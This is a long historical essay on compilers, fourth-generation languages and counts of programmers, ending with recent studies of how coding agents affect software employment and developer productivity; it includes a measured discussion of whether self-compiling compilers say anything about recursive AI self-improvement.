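Programmers in 1954 had good reason to doubt that a machine could write efficient code. The automatic programming systems they had tried slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Those computers had no hardware for calculating with very large and very small numbers, so programs spent most of their time in slow arithmetic routines, and inefficiencies elsewhere hardly mattered. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware about ten times faster, which left inefficiencies "nowhere to hide", as Backus put it. He believed that a compiler whose programs ran at half the speed of hand-written ones would be in serious danger of rejection.

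Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, hoping for suggestions, but got almost none. Most listeners had heard glowing descriptions of earlier systems and did not believe that the compiled programs would be efficient. The FORTRAN team was also too optimistic. Its first report, in 1954, predicted that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging, and for more than two years the team kept expecting to finish in about six months.

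Pride was also involved, because programmers regarded their work as a creative art. Backus thought they were right, though he later compared them to a priesthood guarding its mysteries. But people could compare running times without settling whether programming was an art. IBM released the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957. A year later, a survey of 26 computing centres with 704s found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 machines whose owners could use it.

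The holdouts could still write some code by hand. FORTRAN II, released in 1958, let a program call routines written in machine language. Programmers who thought they could produce better code than the compiler for a critical calculation could write that part themselves and use FORTRAN for the rest.

### COBOL and the manager who could read programs

FORTRAN was for scientists and engineers. Hopper's team developed FLOW-MATIC, a language made of English words, for business users. According to IEEE's *Grace Hopper's Compiler and Programming Language Work, 1952-1959*, FLOW-MATIC led to COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language). A committee of computer makers and government users designed COBOL in 1959 with US Defense Department backing, and the department soon all but required the computers it bought to have a COBOL compiler.

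A line of COBOL might be:

`MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY.`

COBOL's supporters hoped that managers could read, and perhaps even write, programs like this. Anyone can read that line, but a manager who wants to know whether the program calculates overtime correctly has to find every other line that changes HOURS, RATE or PAY, work out the order in which they run, and check what happens to someone whose rate changed midweek. English words make a program's vocabulary easier to understand, but not its logic. Managers mostly left COBOL to programmers, whose numbers kept growing.

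This matters for oversight, because AI systems also write code in languages that people can read. A reviewer may understand every line of a long program and still not know whether it does what it should.

### Why people stopped reading the output

At first, FORTRAN's users could check the compiler's work by requesting its output in symbolic form, which they could read and alter. Backus and colleagues also suggested adding statements that printed intermediate results, to compare with values calculated by hand. Over the following decades, most programmers stopped looking at machine instructions, with good reason.

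One difference between compilers and coding agents is that programming languages have a definition of what each statement must do, which English instructions lack. American standards bodies published such definitions as standards for FORTRAN in 1966 and COBOL in 1968. If a compiled program misbehaves, its author can check the standard to see whether the mistake is in the program or the compiler.

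Translation is also repeatable, since the same compiler with the same settings normally turns the same source code into the same instructions. A fault that one user finds is therefore present for everybody, and one correction fixes it for everybody. Through the summer of 1957, FORTRAN users across the country reported problems by telegram, letter and telephone. Hal Stern, a member of the FORTRAN team, passed each problem to whoever had written the relevant part, then sent correction cards to every computing centre.

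Compiler testing became more systematic in the 1970s, when Hopper, back on active duty in the Navy, led work on test programs that checked whether COBOL compilers followed the standard. Passing these tests does not prove that a compiler is correct, and researchers have since found how many errors can remain.

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah tested compilers with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random programs in the C language (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong instructions for others.

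This was the old method of giving one calculation to two human computers. Compilers could in principle share a mistake, as Blanch's staff had, but the Utah researchers never saw a majority of them agree on a wrong answer. Random programs are much stranger than the ones people write, so ordinary users would rarely have run into most of the 325 bugs, and compilers may still have been very reliable in daily use. But the bugs do show that people came to trust compilers long before anyone had made them correct.

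CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria, comes with a mathematical proof that the machine instructions it produces will do only what the definition of the C language allows the original program to do. A computer has checked every step of the proof. By 2009 the compiler and its proof ran to about 42,000 lines and had taken roughly three person-years of work. The programs it produced were about 12% slower than those from GCC at a common optimisation setting. When the Utah team tested CompCert, the few errors they found were in parts that the proof did not cover. They tested a later version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong output.

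Even this guarantee covers only the translation of the source code. If a programmer writes a program that pays overtime at the wrong rate, the version CompCert produces will make the same mistake. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, warned that trusting a program also means trusting the people who made the tools used to build it, including earlier compilers.

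### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can write it in the language it translates. It can then translate the code for its own next version, which makes it somewhat like a machine that builds its successor. Backus credits the Italian computer scientist Corrado Böhm with the first description of such a compiler, in 1954. By 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT had a working LISP compiler written in LISP, a language AI researchers used.

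To get started, people write a first, simple compiler by some other means and use it to translate a better one. *The Compiler Singularity*, an online tutorial from Stanford University, builds a compiler this way in many small stages. At one stage, the author adds support for comments, spaces and longer names. The existing compiler cannot handle these, so the author has to strip them out of the new compiler's source code before compiling it. The source code of the next version can then use them. A person devises and writes every new feature, but each one makes the next easier to write.

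Now suppose that the new compiler is an optimising one, which makes programs run twice as fast. To begin with, only an old, non-optimising compiler is available to translate it. With invented times, repeated recompilation goes like this:

| Version of the optimising compiler | Translated by | Time it needs to compile a test program | Running time of the test program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old compiler | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
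| 2 | Version 1 | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | Version 2 | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

Version 1 produces fast programs but is slow itself, because the old compiler did not optimise it. Compiling the same source code with version 1 produces version 2, which is twice as fast. Both versions translate code in exactly the same way, so compiling that source code again with version 2 produces an identical copy of version 2, with no further speedup.

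As a standard test, GCC's developers compile GCC three times and compare the second result with the third. If the two differ, something is wrong.

A compiler that could search for optimisations until it ran out of time would be an exception, because a faster version would get further, but this doesn't change much. Suppose the first recompilation makes such a compiler 30% faster, and each later round gains a third as much as the one before. The gains are 30, 10, 3.3, 1.1 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 45%. The compiler's speed would keep growing at a steady pace only if each round gained as much as the last.

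In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compares the self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond. If a person earning $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, their annual income rises to $100,500, but it never rises again if they spend the $500. If they keep reinvesting most of the interest, their income grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the second investor, and illustrates this with chip designers who are software running on the chips they design. If their first doubling of computer speed takes 18 months, the next takes 9, because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes 4.5. All these periods add up to only 36 months. He calls the scenario unrealistic and notes that physical limits would intervene. Real chip designers only use computers, and he guessed that giving them machines ten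 years older would hardly slow them down. One reader objected that such old hardware could not simulate a modern chip.

### Chiang's argument and the replies

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang drew the opposite conclusion from the self-compiling compiler in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay. He went through the same sequence as in the table above and pointed out that the second optimising compiler can only make copies of itself, so a program can improve itself but then stops improving. He saw no reason to expect an AI program to do any better. In his view, recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, where many people build on one another's work.

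Some replies accept the comparison but dispute what follows from it. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* calls the analogy good, but argues that an AI system needs to produce only a slightly better successor each time, since many small steps add up to a large one. That is true if the steps stay the same size, but if they shrink quickly enough, as in the example that stopped at 45%, a thousand of them may add up to very little. *Until Its Time Comes* objects that Chiang imagines a program recompiling itself in isolation, whereas real AI systems draw on outside data and improve through the work of many researchers. This describes AI development fairly, but it is also close to Chiang's own view that the improvement happens across a whole society.

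The more serious objection is that a compiler applies only the optimisations its developers put into it, whereas a researcher invents new ones. Recompiling the compiler doesn't add any, but whenever a person adds one to its source code, the next version is better and the process can continue. The table shows that a fixed method soon runs out of gains when applied to itself, but it isn't evidence about a system that can change the method.

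AI systems can already write compilers. In 2026, Nicholas Carlini set a team of Claude agents to build a C compiler and then, in the words of his report's title, "(Mostly) Walked Away". This is more than any compiler has done by recompiling itself. But people have been writing C compilers since the 1970s, and building another one is different from discovering a new optimisation.

Inventing new optimisations does not guarantee rapid progress. Compiler writers have always been able to use their own compilers to build better ones, and they have had plenty of new ideas. Yet in the late 1990s the computer scientist Todd Proebsting roughly estimated that better optimisation doubled the speed of programs only about once every 18 years, which is 4% a year. Computer hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

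## Attempts to do without programmers, and the growth of the profession

By the early 1970s, computers were getting cheaper and programmers more expensive. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974) noted in *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, that this gave manufacturers a strong reason to design machines that needed fewer specialists. The study predicted that simpler languages, ready-made packages and "software that can write software" would slow the growth in demand for programmers. From about 1980, companies sold a series of tools promising that customers would hardly need programmers. The tools took over a good deal of work, but the profession kept growing.

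### Fourth-generation languages

People in the industry counted machine code as the first generation of programming languages, assembly language as the second, and languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL as the third. In *Application Development Without Programmers* (Martin, 1982), the consultant James Martin promoted a fourth, in which users describe the result they want and the machine works out the steps. Customers had reason to be interested because programmers could not keep up with demand, according to *fourth generation language*, an entry in a 1997 computing dictionary.

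Some of the earliest tools of this kind generated reports. The user described the format of the data and the layout of the report, and the tool did the rest. The database language SQL, which people often class as fourth-generation, works in a similar way. This line asks for the total pay in each department:

`SELECT DEPARTMENT, SUM(PAY) FROM STAFF GROUP BY DEPARTMENT`

A COBOL programmer would have written instructions to open the file, read the records one by one, add each person's pay to the right total and print the results. The SQL system works out these steps itself, but somebody still has to decide whether the totals should include people who left in March.

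Roger Clarke, an information systems consultant, records a common argument for expecting large productivity gains from new programming languages. Programmers seemed to write about the same number of lines a day in every generation of language, so if one line of a new language replaced ten lines of COBOL, they would get ten times as much done. FORTRAN's record suggests that this was too optimistic, since each statement replaced about seven machine instructions but the language cut programming costs only by a factor of about four.

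Users found fourth-generation languages good for reports and database work, and later for some websites, but seldom used them for much else. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, offered an explanation in *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). He accepted that a machine can generate a program from a description of the problem, but only when a few numbers are enough to describe the problem, people already know many ways of solving it, and there are clear rules for choosing between them. Sorting a list meets these conditions. Ordinary software rarely does, and Brooks could not see how the technique would extend to it.

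### Diagrams, spreadsheets and websites

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools targeted the design stage. An analyst drew diagrams of how information moved through a business, and the tool stored them and checked that they were consistent. The more ambitious tools also generated code from the diagrams, so in principle nobody would need to write any.

Brooks dismissed the idea of programming with diagrams before CASE sales peaked. He argued that a chip can be drawn because it is flat, whereas a program has no shape. A diagram of the order in which a program's steps run leaves out how its data fit together, and drawing both on top of each other produces a tangle. He also observed that programmers usually drew their flowcharts after writing the program. His complaint that screens were too small is now out of date, and he argued from experience, without trials of the tools. But CASE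 did not remove the need for programmers, and some of its features, such as automatic checks for inconsistencies, ended up in programmers' own tools.

Spreadsheets came much closer to what Martin had promised. An accountant types formulas into cells, and when a number changes, the spreadsheet recalculates every figure that depends on it. By 1986, according to Brooks, people routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for many jobs that would once have required a custom program in COBOL. Many of these people could not have written a program, but they were good at solving new problems with these tools. No official count of programmers includes them, although they were doing work that programmers used to do.

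The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recalls that "no code" later became a buzzword, once tools like WordPress let people create websites without programming. But successful websites grew more complex, and companies began to hire separate specialists for the pages that visitors see and for the servers behind them. Then they also had to build versions for smartphones. O'Reilly's company sells books and training to programmers, so he has an interest in their future, and he gives no figures for how many sites people built without them. Still, his account shows how a tool can remove the need for programmers in simple jobs while the number of complicated jobs grows.

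### Deciding what to say

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident, terms he took from Aristotle. He wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." The essential work is deciding exactly what the program should do in every case and how its parts fit together. The accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting them to run on a particular machine.

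This puts a ceiling on what a better language can achieve. If a is the share of effort that goes into accidental work, a tool that eliminates all of it multiplies productivity by

1 / (1 − a)

If accidental work takes up half the effort, removing all of it would at most double productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes up at least nine tenths of the effort. Brooks believed that by 1986 essential work took up most of the time, though he had no measurements. He said most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, and he thought no other single advance had done as much. He expected later languages to achieve less because the worst of the accidental difficulty was already gone. He also predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

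The distinction also explains why customers could not simply describe what they wanted and let a tool build it. Brooks thought customers usually did not know what they wanted until they had tried a version of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. This makes his division less neat than the formula suggests, because a tool that makes an idea easier to express also lets people find out sooner that the idea is wrong, which saves some essential work too.

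The ceiling applies only to tools for expressing decisions that someone else has made. Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to change this, but a system that can choose a sensible design, or notice that the customer has asked for the wrong thing, does essential work.

### Counting the profession

Nobody kept official counts of programmers in the 1950s. *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the System Development Corporation (SDC), reports that an industry directory listed 1,200 in the United States in 1955. Most of them worked on fairly simple business programs, and experts later agreed that only about 200 people in the country were experienced programmers. Early estimates called for about a hundred programmers on a single SDC project, the Air Force's computerised air defence system, but by 1959 more than 800 were working on it. SDC recruited people who barely knew what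 a programmer was and at first gave them eight weeks of training.

Critchlow and colleagues counted 176,500 programmers in 1970, along with 102,700 systems analysts, who studied business problems and worked out how computers could deal with them. Another study from the 1970s, *Enumerating full-time programmers*, put the number of programmers at 180,000 in 1973, well below earlier reports. It advised colleges to reconsider whether so many programming courses were worthwhile as job training.

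*Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016), a US Census Bureau report, has the best long series, which includes managers and help-desk staff as well as people who write software. For 2022 the table uses a BLS survey of employers, reported in *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023).

| Year | Number in the US | Who is in the count | Source |
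|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1,200 | Programmers in an industry directory | Baum |
| 1970 | 176,500 | Programmers | Critchlow and colleagues |
| 1970 | 450,000 | All information technology (IT) workers | Beckhusen |
| 1980 | 781,000 | All IT workers | Beckhusen |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | All IT workers | Beckhusen |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | All IT workers | Beckhusen |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | All IT workers | Beckhusen |
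| 2014 | 4.6 million | All IT workers | Beckhusen |
| 2022 | 5.0 million | Computer and mathematical jobs, including statisticians but not IT managers | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The number of IT workers more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2000, when companies were selling fourth-generation languages, computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools and spreadsheets. Critchlow and colleagues expected the number of programmers and analysts to rise by about half during the 1970s, but the broader group that Beckhusen counted grew by 74%.

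The Census Bureau divided IT workers into three occupations in 1970, two in 1980, eight in 2000 and twelve in 2010. Beckhusen converted the older figures to the 2010 definitions using estimates of how each old category divided among the new ones. For example, nearly half the people in the 2000 category "network systems and data communications analysts" were classed as web developers under the 2010 definitions. The totals are therefore more reliable than the figures for any single occupation over time.

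The totals also leave out keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards. In 1970 they were the largest group of computer workers, numbering 300,000. Critchlow and colleagues predicted that their number would fall by about a fifth by 1980, partly because airline ticket agents and other staff would type data straight into terminals. Adding the keypunch operators to Beckhusen's 1970 figure would reduce the growth by 2014 from about tenfold to about sixfold, or slightly more than sixfold if the 2014 total included the remaining data-entry typists.

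### Fewer programmers, more developers

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, a programmer turns designs by software developers and engineers into instructions a computer can follow. Developers analyse what users need and design the software. The duties overlap in practice, but the official definitions resemble Brooks's distinction between saying something and deciding what to say.

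The number of software developers has grown while the number of programmers has fallen. Beckhusen counted 1.1 million software developers in 2014, and the BLS found 1,534,790 in May 2022. In census survey data, the number of programmers fell from 438,674 in 2014 (Data USA, *Computer programmers (Legacy)*) to 427,639 in 2018 and 297,506 in 2024 (Data USA, *Computer programmers*). The BLS survey found only 132,740 programmers in 2022. The census asks people about their own work while the BLS asks employers, and evidently many people who call themselves programmers have employers who classify them as something else.

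Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, discussed this split in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something people can rely on. Programmers mostly execute, while software engineers are responsible for all three. He thinks demand for the two began to diverge more than twenty years ago, and he predicts similar splits in other fields as AI improves.

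Some of the split is only a change of labels. In The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger points out that the BLS revised its categories in 1983 and 2000, and suggests that some of the programmers who disappeared from the statistics after 2000 were counted in another category. The boundary had never been clear. Critchlow and colleagues visited over 130 computer sites and found people with the title "programmer-analyst" at 14 of them. At some small sites, one manager did all the analysis and programming, so official statistics would have shown no programmers there.

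The BLS says that automation is reducing the need for programmers and that some of their more skilled tasks are likely to pass to developers. The fall in programmer jobs is therefore probably part real and part relabelling, but the job counts don't show how much is due to each. If most of it is real, the people most at risk in AI research are engineers who mainly implement other people's experiments.

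### Did employment grow 10,000-fold?

In the same keynote, Narayanan said that each wave of programming technology since machine code had raised productivity by "nearly an order of magnitude", while software engineering employment had grown by "a factor of something like 10,000". He did not give a starting year or a current total.

The claim of 10,000-fold growth is too high for the United States alone. Developers, programmers, testers and web developers together held about 1.95 million jobs there in May 2022, about 1,600 times the 1,200 programmers of 1955. Starting from the 200 experienced programmers instead gives a ratio close to 10,000, but that compares a count without beginners to one that includes them.

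A world total makes the claim more plausible, although market researchers disagree widely about what that total is. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* gives 13.4 million professional developers in 2023, and Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives 27 million developers. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) arrives at 48.4 million, including amateurs. In *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* (2025), Bilic Arar reports that 36.5 million of an earlier SlashData total were professionals. Dividing each figure by 10,000 gives the number of programmers there would have to have been at the start:

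| Current world total | Starting number needed |
|---|---|
| 13.4 million (professionals) | 1,340 |
| 27 million | 2,700 |
| 36.5 million (professionals) | 3,650 |
| 48.4 million (including amateurs) | 4,840 |

The American directory listed 1,200 programmers, and there were presumably some more abroad, so the world probably passed the lowest of these numbers around 1955 and the others within a few years. Narayanan's figure is therefore about right for the whole world since the mid-1950s. The factor would be much larger if counted from the late 1940s, when only a handful of people programmed computers.

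Most of that growth came early. In the United States, the number of programmers rose nearly 150-fold between 1955 and 1970. From 1970 to 2022, the number of people in software jobs grew about elevenfold, or ninefold if both counts include systems analysts. Any occupation that starts with a few hundred people and becomes common will grow by a large multiple, so the growth since 1970 is a better guide to what happens when new tools reach an established profession.

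The productivity half of the claim is harder to support. Brooks estimated that high-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold, and he thought no other advance had matched them. By his formula, four successive tenfold gains would mean that 99.99% of the original effort had been accidental. A job that now takes one day would have taken 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. That is believable for an online shop if its builders would otherwise have had to write the operating system, the database and the browser too, but not for a short program to calculate a table.

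The employment identity shows how much more software these numbers imply. Output grows by the growth in the number of people multiplied by the growth in what each person produces. Narayanan did not say how many waves there had been, so suppose there were four after the starting year:

| Productivity gain per wave | Gain after four waves | Growth in employment | Growth in software output |
|---|---|---|---|
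| × 10 | × 10,000 | × 10,000 | × 100 million |
| × 5 | × 625 | × 10,000 | × 6.25 million |
| × 2 | × 16 | × 10,000 | × 160,000 |

Narayanan explains the growth in employment by saying that the amount of code to write rose by orders of magnitude. Output has to rise if there are more programmers and each produces more, but this does not explain why anyone wanted a hundred million times as much software.

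### What the totals cannot show

Whether the tools created jobs depends on how many programmers there would have been without them. If productivity has risen tenfold four times since 1955, producing today's software by the methods of that year would take 10,000 times today's workforce, or 134 billion people even on the lowest estimate of how many programmers there are now. Without the tools, people would have written much less software. The elasticity of demand for software determines whether that smaller amount would have employed more or fewer programmers than there are now.

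The totals for productivity and employment aren't enough to work out the elasticity, because cheaper programming was certainly not the only cause of the growth in employment. Brooks wrote in 1986 that the amount of computing a dollar bought had risen a millionfold in 30 years. If cheaper programming had been the only cause, 10,000-fold rises in both productivity and employment would imply an elasticity of exactly 2, by the formula A^(ε−1).

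His figures for payroll software show that cheaper hardware did far more than better languages could to bring computing within reach of new customers. In 1960, a company that paid $2 million for a computer might spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program, for a total of $2.25 million. If programmers had been ten times as productive, the total would have fallen by only 10%, to $2.025 million. By the 1980s an office machine cost $50,000, so even with the same $250,000 program the total would have been $300,000, or 87% less than in 1960 before adjusting for inflation.

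But it did not create programming jobs in proportion. Hardly anyone who bought a $50,000 computer would pay $250,000 for a program to run on it, so companies bought ready-made packages and changed their payroll procedures to fit, which study after study in the 1950s and 1960s had found they would refuse to do. One team of programmers could now serve thousands of customers. Beckhusen reports that annual sales of personal computers rose from just over a million in 1980 to nearly 20 million in 1990, while the number of American IT workers roughly doubled.

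## Coding agents and software jobs since 2022

The number of software developers in the United States has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though probably more slowly than before. The number of developers in their early twenties has fallen. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to these changes, partly because rising interest rates, the end of a hiring boom and a tax change all hit software companies in 2022.

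### How many people have software jobs

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, puts the number of US developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. By his estimate, output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more. Bessen calls the recent productivity figures only suggestive because they cover three years. He also warns that demand for software could one day stop responding to lower prices, as demand for cloth did.

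A growing workforce may still be smaller than it would have been without AI. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto looked for such a shortfall in the US government's monthly household survey. They defined "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of all workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year after its release. In the industries that employ the most coders, it stopped growing after the release.

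Those industries might have been doing badly overall, so Crane and Soto compared coders with other workers in the same industries. Suppose an industry employs 400 coders and 600 other people, and the number of other people grows by 5%. If nothing has happened to coders in particular, there should now be 420 of them. If there are only 408, Crane and Soto would attribute the missing 12 to something specific to coders. With this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. This comparison can't establish whether AI was the cause, because anything else that made companies want fewer coders relative to other staff would produce the same result.

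Bessen's extra 400,000 developers represent growth of almost 20% in just over three years, much faster than the 1% a year that Crane and Soto found. Job titles probably explain part of the difference. Crane and Soto's group includes programmers, whose numbers were already falling, and some of Bessen's new developers may be doing work that programmers used to do. Payroll records conflict with both findings, at least for the earlier years. ADP Research, part of the largest US payroll company, found that the US had fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018.

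News reports often use the "information sector" as a measure of technology jobs. The sector lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026, according to HCAMag's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026), while the overall economy was doing well. But it also includes publishing and broadcasting, and it leaves out the computer services firms that employ about a third of all coders.

### Young workers in the payroll records

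The most influential study of AI and young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses ADP's records. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divides the ranking into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

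Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups ended up with 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they started with). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

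The pattern is similar for software developers. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, showed a large decline in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, smaller declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone else. *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* (Batycka, 2026) reports a drop of nearly 20%, from Stanford's AI Index, but that figure applies only to the youngest group, not to all developers as the headline suggests.

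Companies mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs less often than before. The decline was steepest in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. There was no such pattern in occupations where they mainly used it to learn, check their work or improve a draft with it. This fits AI as an explanation better than the business cycle.

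### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. They tested several rival explanations by comparing young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points.

| Test | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
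|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Adjusting for remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Adjusting for education | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Leaving out computer occupations | | −19.0 |
| Leaving out technology firms | | −16.6 |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Adjusting for higher rates hardly changes the result. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction, so it may miss the effect on office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence that rates explain little of it.

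Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. The job site Indeed's index of US software vacancies reached more than twice its pre-pandemic level in early 2022 and was already falling when ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) likewise dates the start of the deterioration to before the chatbot's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points, relative to the least exposed, by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so the end of the boom could account for only about 13 of them.

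The tax explanation concerns a change to Section 174 of the US tax code. Until 2022, a company could deduct software development costs in the year it incurred them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over at least five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' salaries would have made no profit but owed tax on $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025, but the gap has kept widening.

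Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer both the over-hiring and the tax explanations by leaving out computer occupations and technology firms. This shows that something besides a slump in technology affected young accountants and customer service staff, but it is much weaker evidence about young developers, who are among the people left out. Crane and Soto's method has a similar weakness. The tax change made developers more expensive relative to other staff, and the method would count any resulting job losses as specific to coders.

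Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most, by half or more, possibly because the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling. But language models are also good at textbook knowledge, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. National survey data are another reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, they showed a gap of only about 2 points across the whole economy, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the two sources agreed closely, at 21 and 23 points.

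AI probably accounts for some of the fall in hiring of young developers, especially recently. According to the Stanford dashboard, the decline in occupations exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes. Job vacancies have meanwhile recovered. The blogger Haldar describes a sharp rise in software postings since about mid-2025, while junior employment was falling. The new vacancies may be for experienced people. AI also makes job ads easier to write, so employers may post jobs they are less serious about filling.

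### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make the strongest case that agents will not replace software engineers, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They apply the division of software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has sped up executing, but engineers still have to work out what customers need and understand the product well enough to take responsibility for it.

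In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan put coding and debugging at "maybe one-third" of the work. If that is right, then under Brooks's formula a perfect coding agent could on its own multiply output per engineer by at most 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5. The estimate is rough. A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that in earlier studies, coding took up 9% to 61% of developers' time, which would put the limit between 1.1 and 2.6.

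They also cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. This is what we would expect if writing code had been about a quarter of the work and became eight times faster, while the rest took as long as before. But agents may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing, and a release can contain anything from one small correction to a year's work.

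Narayanan and Kapoor then looked at layoffs that companies or the press had blamed on AI. Jack Dorsey, founder of the payments company Block, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and said AI allowed smaller teams, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap blamed AI for about 1,000 job cuts in April, after an investor campaigned for lower costs. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, journalists connected the decision to its deals with AI companies, but the chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI".

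New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 people laid off in the state. Companies may prefer not to tick the box even when automation played a part.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that none of this tells us much about hiring. They point out that dismissing staff is expensive and loses knowledge, so a company that needs fewer engineers will usually replace fewer of those who leave instead. A lack of AI layoffs is therefore compatible with the slowdown that Crane and Soto measured. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result, but suggest that some of the missing coders may have started businesses, which Crane and Soto's method would not capture.

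A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite also partly counts against their argument. Of over 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had introduced, but 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of it. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe exaggerated stories about AI. But the people who lost those jobs still lost them because of AI, whether or not it could do their work.

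Their prediction is less secure than their account of the past. They accept that AI will take over more decisions, but expect people to move on to harder ones because software keeps getting more complicated. That happened with compilers, but compilers never took over any decisions. They also argue that law and custom can keep people accountable for delivery even if AI becomes reliable enough to work alone. That would be a choice, and a company would be under pressure to stop paying people to check code if its competitors had stopped. If AI could decide and deliver too, the limit of 1.5 would no longer apply.

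### What trials of productivity have found

The best-known controlled trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate that relies on asking people how much AI helps them.

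METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial returned and needed an estimated 18% less time with AI. Another 47 developers needed an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate ruled out a slowdown of up to 9%.

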